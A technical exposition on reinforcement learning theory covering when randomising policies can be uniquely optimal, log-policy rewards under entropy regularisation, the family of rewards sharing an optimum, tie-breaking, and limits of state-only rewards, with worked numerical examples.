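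When two policies differ in several states, choosing between them once is different from choosing between their actions at every step. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway, where an agent can toss a coin once and then walk left or right for good, or toss a new coin at every step. In the two-state example, choosing once between "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" gives frequencies halfway between theirs: 0.375 for staying in each state and 0.125 for each move. A policy that stays put with probability ¾ at every step has the same frequencies, and therefore the same return under every reward. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives a different point in the figure, with a frequency of 0.25 for each stay and each move. But every point inside the figure is a weighted average of the corners, so its return can't exceed the highest return among the corners.

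A policy that randomises only in states it never visits also sits at a corner, because those choices don't affect its frequencies. They don't affect its return either, so other policies have the same return and it still isn't the only optimum.

### When a randomising policy can be the only optimum

This argument assumes that the agent may adopt any policy. If a constraint removes part of the polytope, the remaining point with the highest expected reward can belong to a policy that randomises.

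A limit on a second quantity can make a randomising policy uniquely optimal. Suppose there is one state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and burns one unit of fuel, action 2 gives no reward and burns no fuel, and the agent may burn at most 0.7 units per step on average. Among policies that depend only on the state, the only optimal one takes action 1 with probability 0.7. The fuel limit sets this probability, since doubling the reward doesn't change it. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) bounds how much randomness such limits can require. For a broad class of processes that end, fixing the expected totals of $d$ such quantities leaves a set whose corners each mix at most $d+1$ deterministic rules.

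A randomising policy can also be uniquely optimal when the agent can't tell states apart. Suppose that states 0 and 1 of the running example look alike, so the agent has to use the same probability $p$ of action 1 in both. If the agent gets the indicator reward for "always switch", it is rewarded for action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, so neither action is rewarded in both states.

Its frequency of being in state 1 is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12p$, so it leaves state 0 with frequency $p(\tfrac34-\tfrac12p)$ and leaves state 1 with frequency $(1-p)(\tfrac14+\tfrac12p)$. Adding these and dividing by $1-\gamma=\tfrac12$ gives

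$$J(p)=\tfrac12+2p(1-p).$$

Always taking the same action earns 0.5, taking action 1 with probability $p = 0.9$ earns 0.68, and tossing a fair coin ($p = 0.5$) earns 1, more than any other value of $p$. The same reward that makes "always switch" uniquely optimal for an agent that can see makes the coin toss uniquely optimal for one that can't.

The return is curved because $p$ affects both the agent's choice in each state and how often each state comes up. An agent that favours action 1 spends most of its time in state 1, where action 1 is wrong. If chance alone picked the next state, the return would again be a straight line in $p$, and a randomising policy could at best tie with a deterministic one. So even when two states look alike and need opposite actions, a randomising policy can be strictly better only if the agent's choices influence which state it meets.

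In the geometric picture, Müller and Montúfar show that the frequencies of a blind agent with two actions must also satisfy

$$\eta(0,0)\,\eta(1,1)=\eta(0,1)\,\eta(1,0).$$

This equation multiplies frequencies together, so the frequencies that satisfy it form a curve instead of a flat piece. Here the curve runs from "always go to 0" through the coin toss to "always go to 1". A linear function can have its single highest point partway along a curve.

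In this example, a designer can also choose the probability. If the reward is $2p^*-\tfrac12$ for moving from 0 to 1 and $\tfrac32-2p^*$ for moving from 1 to 0, the agent's only optimal policy is to take action 1 with probability $p^*$. For $p^*=0.7$, the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.1.

### When partial observation still guarantees determinism

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which may not reveal the state. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh et al. (1994) argued that the search for good memoryless policies should include policies that randomise.

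*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which two cells look the same but the agent has to go east in one and west in the other. Any deterministic memoryless policy loops forever without reaching the reward, so the best memoryless policy randomises between east and west.

The best probabilities needn't be equal. In another example, positions 0, 1 and 2 look alike. Action 1 leads from 0 to 1, action 2 leads from 1 to 2, and the wrong action sends the agent back to 0. Position 2 pays a reward, after which the agent starts again. Every deterministic memoryless policy earns nothing. The unique optimum for the average reward per step takes action 1 with probability 0.414 and action 2 with probability 0.586, because a mistake at position 1 loses the progress already made.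 This policy collects the reward on 14.6% of steps, compared with 14.3% when both actions are equally likely.

Montúfar and colleagues also prove that some optimal memoryless policy randomises only at ambiguous observations, meaning those that can come from more than one state. The proof starts from any policy and changes it at one unambiguous observation at a time. The agent knows the state at such an observation, so it can switch to the action with the highest value there without lowering its return. A policy that randomises at an unambiguous observation can therefore never be the only optimum. If $U$ observations are ambiguous and there are $A$ actions, some optimal memoryless policy has at most $U(A-1)$ positive probabilities beyond the one that each observation needs. In the maze, that is $2\times3=6$. In an ordinary MDP, $U=0$ and the policy is deterministic. The bound can't be lowered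 in general, since for some POMDPs every optimal memoryless policy needs that much randomness.

The exception also depends on the agent having no memory. Müller and Montúfar note that with unlimited memory, a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are the agent's probabilities for where it might be. The earlier argument then applies, and a randomising policy can at best tie with a deterministic one. The blind agent rewarded for switching needs to remember only its last action, because action 0 always leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1. It can guess on the first step and switch correctly on every later step, which earns 1.5 instead of the coin toss's 1.

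## How does a log-policy reward single out a policy that randomises?

The ordinary return is linear in an agent's visit frequencies, so a policy that randomises can't be its only maximum. Researchers often add a bonus for randomness to the return, partly so that a learning agent explores. The bonus makes the objective nonlinear, and a suitable reward can then make any full-support policy its unique maximum.

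The usual measure of randomness is the entropy. For a distribution $p$ over actions it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one action is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin toss and 1.10 for three equally likely actions. The entropy-regularised objective of a policy $\pi'$ adds $\lambda$ times the entropy to the reward at every step:

$$J_\lambda(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi'(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

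The positive constant $\lambda$ is the temperature, and a policy that maximises this objective is soft-optimal. At temperature 0 the objective is the ordinary return.

### The reward and the proof

Take any full-support policy $\pi$ and let the reward be

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s).$$

This log-policy reward is never positive, and it is closer to 0 for actions that $\pi$ takes more often. Suppose the agent follows some policy $\pi'$. In state $s$, its average reward plus its entropy bonus is

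$$\lambda\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)-\lambda\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\pi'(a|s)=-\lambda\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi'$ from $\pi$ in that state, written $D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)$. It is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. This follows from the inequality $\log x\le x-1$, which is an equality only at $x=1$. Setting $x=\pi(a|s)/\pi'(a|s)$ and averaging over the actions that $\pi'$ takes gives

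$$-D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\sum_{a:\,\pi'(a|s)>0}\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big)\le 0,$$

and both sides are 0 only if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree on every action.

Adding up over all steps gives the central identity:

$$J_\lambda(\pi')=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The given policy scores exactly 0 from every state. Any other policy differs from it in at least one state and scores less than 0 when it starts there. So $\pi$ is the only soft-optimal policy. (Developers of language models use the same divergence as a penalty, to keep a model close to a reference policy during training.)

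For a policy that takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in a single state, with $\lambda=1$, the rewards are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. The table gives the objective per step for several policies.

| Probabilities | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (the given policy) | −0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.927 | 0.898 | −0.029 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.423 | 1.099 | −0.324 |
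| 1, 0, 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −2.303 | 0 | −2.303 |

Always taking the first action gives the highest reward but no entropy bonus, while the uniform policy gets the largest bonus but takes low-reward actions too often.

Expected reward changes little near its maximum. Moving 0.01 of probability from the first action to the second lowers it by about 0.0003 per step, while moving 0.1 lowers it by about ninety times as much. A learning algorithm can therefore come very close to the maximum while its probabilities are still slightly off. Under the indicator reward, the loss was proportional to the probability of deviating.

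### Why the logarithm is the right reward

With two actions in one state, the average reward is a straight line when plotted against the probability $p$ of the first action, and the entropy is a dome that peaks at $p=\tfrac12$. The average reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy is also a dome, and the slope of the line determines where it peaks. Suppose the given policy has $p=0.8$. The entropy term has slope $\lambda\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39\lambda$ there, so the line must have slope $+1.39\lambda$ for the sum to peak at $p=0.8$. The line's slope is the first action's reward minus the second's, and the log-policy reward makes this difference $\lambda\log0.8-\lambda\log0.2=1.39\lambda$.

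When the rewards are equal, the line is level and the maximum stays at $p=\tfrac12$. So in any MDP whose episodes never end, a constant reward makes the uniformly random policy the only optimum, whereas under the ordinary return it makes every policy optimal. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason for adding such a term when inferring rewards from behaviour.

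The same picture applies to the polytope of visit frequencies from the previous section, where the entropy term bends the flat board of the ordinary return into a dome. For the given policy to be at the top of the dome, the reward must equal the slope of the negative entropy at that policy. With respect to the probabilities in one state, that slope is $\log\pi(a|s)+1$, and the 1 makes no difference because it is the same for every action. Jeon and colleagues show that with respect to the visit frequencies, the 1 cancels and the slope is exactly $\log\pi(a|s)$.

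How sharply the objective curves depends on the environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on the curvature, and this bound shrinks as visits to the least-visited state become rarer. This makes sense because an agent that rarely enters a state loses little by acting differently there.

### The same reward seen as imitation

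The identity is a special case of a more general one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for any bounded reward in a task with a fixed number of steps, a policy falls short of the soft optimum by $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between its distribution over whole histories and that of the soft-optimal policy. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of history probabilities, leaving the sum of the divergences at each step. For the log-policy reward, the soft-optimal policy is $\pi$ and the soft optimum is 0.

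They also show that two ways of learning from an expert give the same answer, even with a limited number of demonstrations. The first searches a set of log-policy rewards for the one under which the expert's demonstrations fall least short of the optimum. The second fits a policy directly, by choosing the one that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Without further restrictions on the reward, the first method therefore provides no more information about the expert than copying the demonstrations does.

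As with the indicator reward, an agent trained on the log-policy reward doesn't need to plan, because every state has the same optimal value, in this case 0. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that an expert's action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the expert is short-sighted.

The log-policy reward also works for tasks that end, because the absorbing state has the same value of 0 as the other states. The same is true of the reward of 0 and −1 for deterministic policies. But adding a constant to every reward before the end brings back the survival bias.

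### Training at a different temperature

The proof needs the temperature in the reward to match the temperature in the objective. Suppose that the reward is still $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, but the agent trains at temperature $\tau$. Define

$$Z(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)^{\lambda/\tau},\qquad \pi_\tau(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)^{\lambda/\tau}}{Z(s)}.$$

The agent's average reward plus bonus in state $s$ is then

$$\tau\log Z(s)-\tau D_{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\tau(\cdot|s)\big).$$

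With a single state, the first term is a constant and the best policy is $\pi_\tau$. When $\lambda=1$ and the original policy has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, training at $\tau=0.5$ squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Training at $\tau=2$ takes their square roots and rescales them to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At very low temperatures the agent almost always takes the first action, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly.

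With several states, the term $\tau\log Z(s)$ acts as a reward for visiting a state, whatever the agent does there. If $\tau<\lambda$, the exponent is greater than 1 and this reward is negative, but it is closer to 0 where $\pi$ is more concentrated on a few actions. The agent therefore also steers towards states where $\pi$ is more predictable. If $\tau>\lambda$, the reward is positive and larger where $\pi$ is more random, so the agent steers towards those states instead.

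In the running two-state example, suppose that $\pi$ tosses a fair coin in state 0 but stays in state 1 with probability 0.9. At $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, the agent loses 0.35 on each visit to state 0 and 0.10 on each visit to state 1. Both actions in state 0 earn the same reward, so a short-sighted agent would still toss a fair coin there. An agent that looks ahead moves to state 1 more than half the time, because it loses less there. The table shows how often it moves from state 0 to state 1.

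| Training temperature | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 1 (matches the reward) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 47% |

These figures come from the general form of the soft-optimal policy. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, with entropy bonuses included. As Cao and colleagues set out, the soft-optimal policy and its value at temperature $\tau$ are

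$$\pi^*(a|s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau}\Big),\qquad V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

The first formula is the softmax, which turns any list of values into probabilities that favour the higher ones.

The wrong temperature also gives an agent an incentive to change the length of an episode. For the three-action policy above, each further step is worth −0.31 at $\tau=0.5$ and +0.94 at $\tau=2$. An agent that can influence when the episode ends therefore gains by ending it early at $\tau=0.5$ and by prolonging it at $\tau=2$, much like the learners that Kostrikov and colleagues studied. Multiplying the reward by $\tau/\lambda$ removes all of these distortions if the designer knows the temperature at which the agent will train.

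### Policies that never take some action

A softmax of finite values never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. Every finite reward therefore has a full-support optimum, and under this objective no such reward can make a deterministic policy optimal. With four actions, the indicator reward makes the agent take the chosen action with probability

$$\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau}+3},$$

which is only 0.475 at temperature 1 and 0.9999 at temperature 0.1. A larger reward has the same effect as a lower temperature. At temperature 1, it takes a reward of about 5.7 to reach a probability of 0.99, and no finite reward reaches 1.

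The log-policy reward fails for policies that give some action probability 0, because the logarithm of 0 is $-\infty$. If a reward of $-\infty$ were allowed, the proof would still hold, but such a reward amounts to removing the action from the agent's options.

The indicator reward still works for deterministic policies under the ordinary return. But neither the ordinary return nor the entropy-regularised objective can single out a policy that randomises but leaves some actions out. Under the ordinary return, the previous section's 70/30 mixture of A and B, which never takes C, could at best tie with every other mixture of the two. Under the entropy-regularised objective, the agent always has some chance of taking C. With rewards of $\log0.7$ and $\log0.3$ for A and B and −10 for C, at temperature 1, it keeps A and B in the right proportion but takes C about once in 22,000 steps. The same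 problem arises for a policy that randomises in one state and acts deterministically in another.

The optimal policy gives every action some probability because of how entropy behaves near 0. Raising the probability of an unused action from 0 to a tiny $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to the entropy. Per unit of probability, this bonus is about 14 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. So however low an action's reward is, the entropy bonus outweighs the lost reward when the action's probability is small enough.

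### Other ways to reward randomness

Other measures of randomness can also make the optimal policy unique. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) subtract a general function $\Omega$ of the action probabilities from the reward at each step. Negative entropy is one choice of $\Omega$. They prove that if $\Omega$ is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, then every reward has exactly one optimal policy.

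Jeon and colleagues work backwards from a policy to a reward in this setting. Write $\Omega'_a(\pi)$ for the slope of $\Omega$ with respect to the probability of action $a$, and leave out the state for brevity. Their reward is

$$R(a)=\Omega'_a(\pi)-\sum_b\pi(b)\,\Omega'_b(\pi)+\Omega(\pi).$$

At each step under this reward, a policy $\pi'$ loses the gap between $\Omega(\pi')$ and the tangent to $\Omega$ at $\pi$. This gap, called a Bregman divergence, is never negative, and for a strongly convex $\Omega$ it is 0 only at $\pi'=\pi$. If $\Omega$ is the negative entropy, the gap is the KL divergence and the reward is $\log\pi(a)$, so the earlier proof is a special case.

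The simplest alternative is the function

$$\Omega(p)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_a p(a)^2-1\Big),$$

which is the negative of a quantity named Tsallis entropy. The reward that singles out $\pi$ is then $\pi(a)-\tfrac12\sum_b\pi(b)^2-\tfrac12$, and the loss per step is half the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. For the policy that takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the three rewards are −0.09, −0.49 and −0.79. The policies from the previous section's table now score as follows.

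| Probabilities of A, B, C | Objective per step |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 (the given policy) | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0 | −0.16 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.79 |

Under this objective, any policy is the only optimum for some finite reward, whether the policy is deterministic, gives every action a positive probability, or is something in between.

For a deterministic policy, the formula gives 0 for the policy's own action and −1 for every other, which is the reward that Skalse and colleagues use. In general, it gives each action a reward equal to its probability under $\pi$, minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. Rewarding actions by their probability failed under the ordinary return, but it works here because of the bonus for randomness. The subtracted amount matters when there are several states, because without it an agent would gain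 by moving to states where $\pi$ is more concentrated.

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which bonuses can produce policies that leave actions out. They wanted to avoid the usual entropy bonus, under which an agent sometimes takes even terrible actions, which can be unsafe. They also wanted to avoid deterministic policies, which have no alternative ready if, say, a self-driving car's chosen route is congested. They write the bonus as the average of some function $\phi(\pi(a|s))$, and the result depends on the slope of $x\phi(x)$ as $x$ approaches 0. If the slope is infinite, as it is for the usual entropy, the optimal policy gives every action some probability. If it is finite, the optimal policy drops every action whose value is below a threshold.

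A finite slope allows the optimal policy to give some actions zero probability, but whether it does also depends on the temperature. Li and colleagues prove that the optimal policy approaches the uniform one at high temperatures, whichever bonus is used. With four actions and the quadratic bonus above, the indicator reward gives the chosen action a probability of 1 at any temperature up to 1, but only 0.625 at temperature 2. Adding even a little of the usual entropy makes the slope infinite again, so every action gets a positive probability.

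Reaching policies that give some action probability 0 means giving up smoothness. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) studies decisions under constraints and describes the functions $\Omega$ for which the best decision varies smoothly with its inputs and can be anything inside the allowed range. These functions, which are of Legendre type, become infinitely steep at the edge of the range, so their optimum never lies there. For a policy, the edge is where some action has probability 0. With the quadratic bonus, the optimum can reach the edge, but it abruptly stops moving when an action's probability reaches 0.

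An algorithm may be unable to learn a reward from samples even when the reward exists. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a single state with four actions. When the expert took the actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their method recovered the correct rewards. When the probabilities were 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, an ordinary neural network got the rewards for the first two actions wrong, because there were too few samples of them by the end of training. A network built so that its outputs formed a probability distribution recovered all four, because the probabilities of the two common actions add up to 1, which leaves 0 for the other two.

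### All the rewards with the same optimum

Even under the usual entropy, the log-policy reward is not the only one that singles out $\pi$. Cao and colleagues prove that, at temperature $\lambda$, the rewards for which a full-support policy $\pi$ is soft-optimal are exactly

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of states. The log-policy reward is the case $v=0$.

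If $\pi$ is soft-optimal for some reward, the softmax formula gives $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the reward plus the discounted average of $V$ over the next states, rearranging gives the formula above with $v=V$. Conversely, if the reward has this form, the terms in $v$ are shaping terms with $\Phi=-v$, and they add the same $v(s)$ to every policy's objective from state $s$. The rest of the objective is $-\lambda$ times the same discounted KL divergence as before, so $\pi$ is still the only optimal policy.

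These rewards can look very different from the log-policy reward. Let $\pi$ choose between staying and moving with equal probability in both states of the running example, with $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $v(0)=0$ and $v(1)=2$. The agent then receives −0.69 for staying in state 0, −1.69 for moving to state 1, 1.31 for moving back and 0.31 for staying in state 1. Rewards are much higher in state 1, but the agent still does best to follow $\pi$, because moving to state 1 lowers the immediate reward by 1 and the higher rewards there are worth exactly 1 after discounting.

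Counting gives the size of the family. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, because its probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and one number per state remains free. (Observing the same agent in suitably different environments can pin these down too, up to a constant.)

The indicator reward was far less tightly constrained, since its entries could all change a little without affecting the optimum. Here, any change that isn't shaping moves the optimum, though only slightly if the change is small. Adding 0.1 to the first reward of the policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises the first probability to 0.72. In general, if no entry of the reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the softmax formula implies that no $\log\pi^*(a|s)$ changes by more than

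$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, errors of up to 0.005 in the reward change each action's probability by a factor of at most about 1.11. So under the entropy-regularised objective, the optimal policy changes gradually with every error, instead of staying the same until the errors exceed some margin.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this description of the rewards to other strongly convex functions $\Omega$. If a policy never takes some actions, however, a larger set of rewards makes it optimal. In the example with the quadratic bonus, lowering the reward for C below −0.79 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the agent already never takes C.

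The same work notes that some experts don't fit the model at all, such as one that usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose such an expert takes four actions with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. A log-policy reward reproduces this behaviour exactly, and it is the same for the last three actions. But the expert may have thought one of them nearly as good as the first and another disastrous. Its behaviour shows only which action it ranked highest, so the equal rewards come from the model.

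### Picking one reward by least squares

Anyone who wants a single reward from the family needs a further rule. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward that is smallest on average. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the long-run frequency with which the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. They choose the function $v$ that minimises

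$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big[\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]^2.$$

There can be infinitely many states, in which case an integral replaces the sum. The minimum is unique because a non-zero $v$ produces a non-zero shaping term. Measured with the same weights, the shaping term is at least $1-\gamma$ times as large as $v$.

With a single state, the rule adds a constant that makes the expert's average reward 0. If the expert takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\lambda=1$, the constant is the expert's entropy, 0.80, and the rewards become 0.45, −0.81 and −1.50. If the expert is uniformly random, the rule gives a reward of 0 everywhere, in any MDP.

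Belomestny and colleagues present this reward as a standard representative of the family. The expert's behaviour fits every member equally well, so this may not be the reward the expert was maximising, but it gives statisticians a definite target. They estimate the policy from demonstrations, then take logarithms and apply the least-squares rule. The rule doesn't magnify errors in the estimated log-probabilities, and if the set of candidate policies contains the expert's, the squared error in the reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observed steps. This guarantee assumes that every candidate policy gives each action at least some minimum probability, and it weakens as that minimum approaches 0.

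## How much does the demand for a unique optimum rule out?

Every reward has exactly one optimal policy under the entropy-regularised objective, so demanding a unique optimum excludes no reward. Under the ordinary return, the demand excludes the constant reward and every policy that randomises. It excludes no deterministic policies if the reward may depend on the action, but can exclude almost all of them if the reward may depend only on the state.

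### Breaking a tie

Suppose a deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward $R$ but ties with other policies. Batra proves that a small multiple of the indicator reward always breaks the tie in its favour. For any $\varepsilon>0$, let

$$R_\varepsilon(s,a)=\begin{cases}R(s,a)+\varepsilon & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ R(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under the indicator reward alone, every deviation has an advantage of −1, and adding two rewards adds their advantages. The extra term therefore lowers each deviating action's advantage by exactly $\varepsilon$, from at most 0 to at most $-\varepsilon$, so $\pi$ is the only optimum.

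The first section described a reward under which "always switch" and "always go to 1" tie, because staying in state 1 gives a reward of exactly 1/3. Adding 0.001 to the reward for each of the two moves in either policy makes that policy the only optimum. If episodes can end, subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the reward for every action the policy doesn't take is safer, just as the 0/−1 reward was safer than the indicator reward.

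Conversely, if a sequence of rewards that each make $\pi$ the only optimum converges, $\pi$ is also optimal for the limit, though perhaps not uniquely, because advantages change continuously with the reward. The rewards for which $\pi$ is optimal are therefore the ones for which it is the only optimum, plus the boundary of that set. Batra uses this to show that an observer who learns the optimal actions only for rewards with a unique optimum can infer as much about the environment's transition probabilities as one who learns them for every reward $R(s,a)$, including those with ties.

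### How rare ties are

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state, their values there are equal only when the reward satisfies a particular linear equation. The solutions of each such equation have zero volume in the space of all reward tables, and there are only finitely many pairs of policies. So if we draw every entry of the table from a normal distribution, the optimum is unique with probability 1.

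Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves the corresponding result for state-only rewards. For almost every such reward, all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. They can still differ in how they choose between actions with identical transition probabilities, because no state-only reward can favour one of those actions over another. Turner also proves that for almost every state-only reward, no policy that mixes actions with different transition probabilities is optimal, even tied with others. The set of rewards that make such a policy optimal has zero volume.

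Random rewards make some deterministic policies optimal more often than others. In the two-state example, if we draw the four rewards independently from the same normal distribution, "always switch" is the only optimum 29.6% of the time, "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" 28.5% each, and "always stay" 13.4%. These probabilities depend on the angles of the four-sided shape formed by the possible visit frequencies. "Always stay" is at the corner with the widest angle, so fewer of the random rewards make it optimal.

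The rewards that people write are not random, however, and often produce ties. On a five-by-five grid with a reward for reaching the far corner, an agent that moves one cell at a time has 70 equally short routes. Turner also shows that the optimal deterministic policies are all the ways of picking one optimal action in each state, so their number is the product of the numbers of optimal actions in each state. With two states and two actions, the product can be 1, 2 or 4. This is another way to see why, as Skalse and colleagues found, exactly three policies can never all be optimal.

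### Rewards that depend only on the state

People often care about situations, such as a clean room or a won chess position, rather than the actions that lead to them. A state-only reward $R(s)$ expresses this kind of goal, and for such rewards the demand for a unique optimum is a substantial restriction.

In the running example, action $a$ leads to state $a$ from either state, so the agent has the same choice wherever it is. The reward for its current state doesn't depend on its next action, so only the values of the two possible next states matter. The state with the higher reward has the higher value.

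| Policy | Optimal when | The only optimum when |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | $R(0)\ge R(1)$ | $R(0)>R(1)$ |
| Always go to 1 | $R(1)\ge R(0)$ | $R(1)>R(0)$ |
| Always stay | $R(0)=R(1)$ | never |
| Always switch | $R(0)=R(1)$ | never |

All four policies are weakly optimal for some state-only reward, but the last two are optimal only for a constant reward. An entropy bonus removes the ties, but state-only rewards still can't make every policy optimal, because the soft-optimal policy has the same action probabilities in both states.

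The same argument works for $n$ states if the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in one step. There are $n^n$ deterministic policies. The agent has the same $n$ destinations in every state, so any uniquely optimal policy chooses the same destination in every state. Only $n$ policies do this, which is 4 out of 256 for four states and 10 out of 10 billion for ten.

With three states A, B and C, one excluded policy cycles from A to B to C and back to A forever. In A the agent picks B over C, so B would have to be worth more than C. In B it picks C over A, so C would have to be worth more than A. In C it picks A over B, so A would have to be worth more than B. No three numbers can satisfy all three conditions. Such circular preferences are a textbook example of irrationality, because someone who holds them could pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with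 and less money. Here, requiring a policy to be uniquely optimal under a state-only reward amounts to requiring consistent preferences.

### The inequality behind these cases

The general test is the condition that Ng and Russell gave in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which the first section set out. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it by noting that $R(s)$ is the same for every action and so drops out of the comparison between actions. With $V^\pi$ for the list of the policy's values, the weak form, which must hold for every state and action, is

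$$\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)V^\pi\ge 0,$$

and it is equivalent to $\pi$ being optimal. The strict form replaces $\ge$ with $>$ for every action other than $\pi(s)$, and it is equivalent to $\pi$ being the only optimum.

If the reward also depends on the action, the left-hand side gains the term $\big(R(s,\pi(s))-R(s,a)\big)/\gamma$ for $\gamma>0$. A designer can make this term as large as necessary for each state and action separately, so the strict form always has a solution. Without the term, the inequality depends only on the values of the next states, and a next state's value is the same whichever state leads to it.

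To check whether a policy can pass the strict test, we can leave the reward aside and look for the values. Suppose there is a list of scores $v(s)$ such that the policy's action always leads to a higher average score than any alternative. Then the reward

$$R(s)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,\pi(s))\,v(s')$$

gives the policy exactly the values $v$, and the policy is the only optimum. Conversely, if some state-only reward makes it the only optimum, the policy's own values are such a list. Turner proves a more general version, in which a set of deterministic policies is the full set of optimal ones for some state-only reward exactly when it is the full set of policies that maximise the average score of the next state, for some scores. It follows that the discount factor makes no difference to which policies qualify. A policy that some state-only reward singles out in a patient agent can also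 be singled out in an agent that looks barely one step ahead, though usually by a different reward.

Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities, describes the policies that fail. A policy fails exactly when its choices can cancel, meaning that there are non-negative weights $w(s,a)$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_{s,\;a\ne\pi(s)}w(s,a)\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)=0.$$

"Always stay" fails because it leads to state 0 instead of state 1 when in state 0, and the reverse when in state 1. With equal weights, these two differences in transition probabilities add up to zero. The circular policy fails in the same way after three steps. If two actions in a state have identical transition probabilities, the difference between them is already zero, so any policy that takes either one there fails. A policy that takes a third action in that state can still pass.

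For state-only rewards, Batra's tie-breaking argument works only for policies that pass the strict test, meaning that some state-only reward makes them uniquely optimal. Adding a small multiple of that reward breaks any tie in the policy's favour. If a policy fails the test and no two actions are equivalent, it is optimal only for a set of rewards with zero volume. The test therefore removes exactly the policies whose optimality depends on some rewards being precisely balanced.

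### When the restriction is severe

Batra gives an example in which the actions have uncertain effects. The table shows the probability that each action leads to state 1 in two environments.

| | $a$ in state 0 | $b$ in state 0 | $a$ in state 1 | $b$ in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second environment | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In both environments, $b$ is more likely than $a$ to lead to state 1 from either state. The only optimum is therefore to take $b$ everywhere if $R(1)>R(0)$ and $a$ everywhere if $R(1)<R(0)$. No state-only reward makes it uniquely optimal to take $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other.

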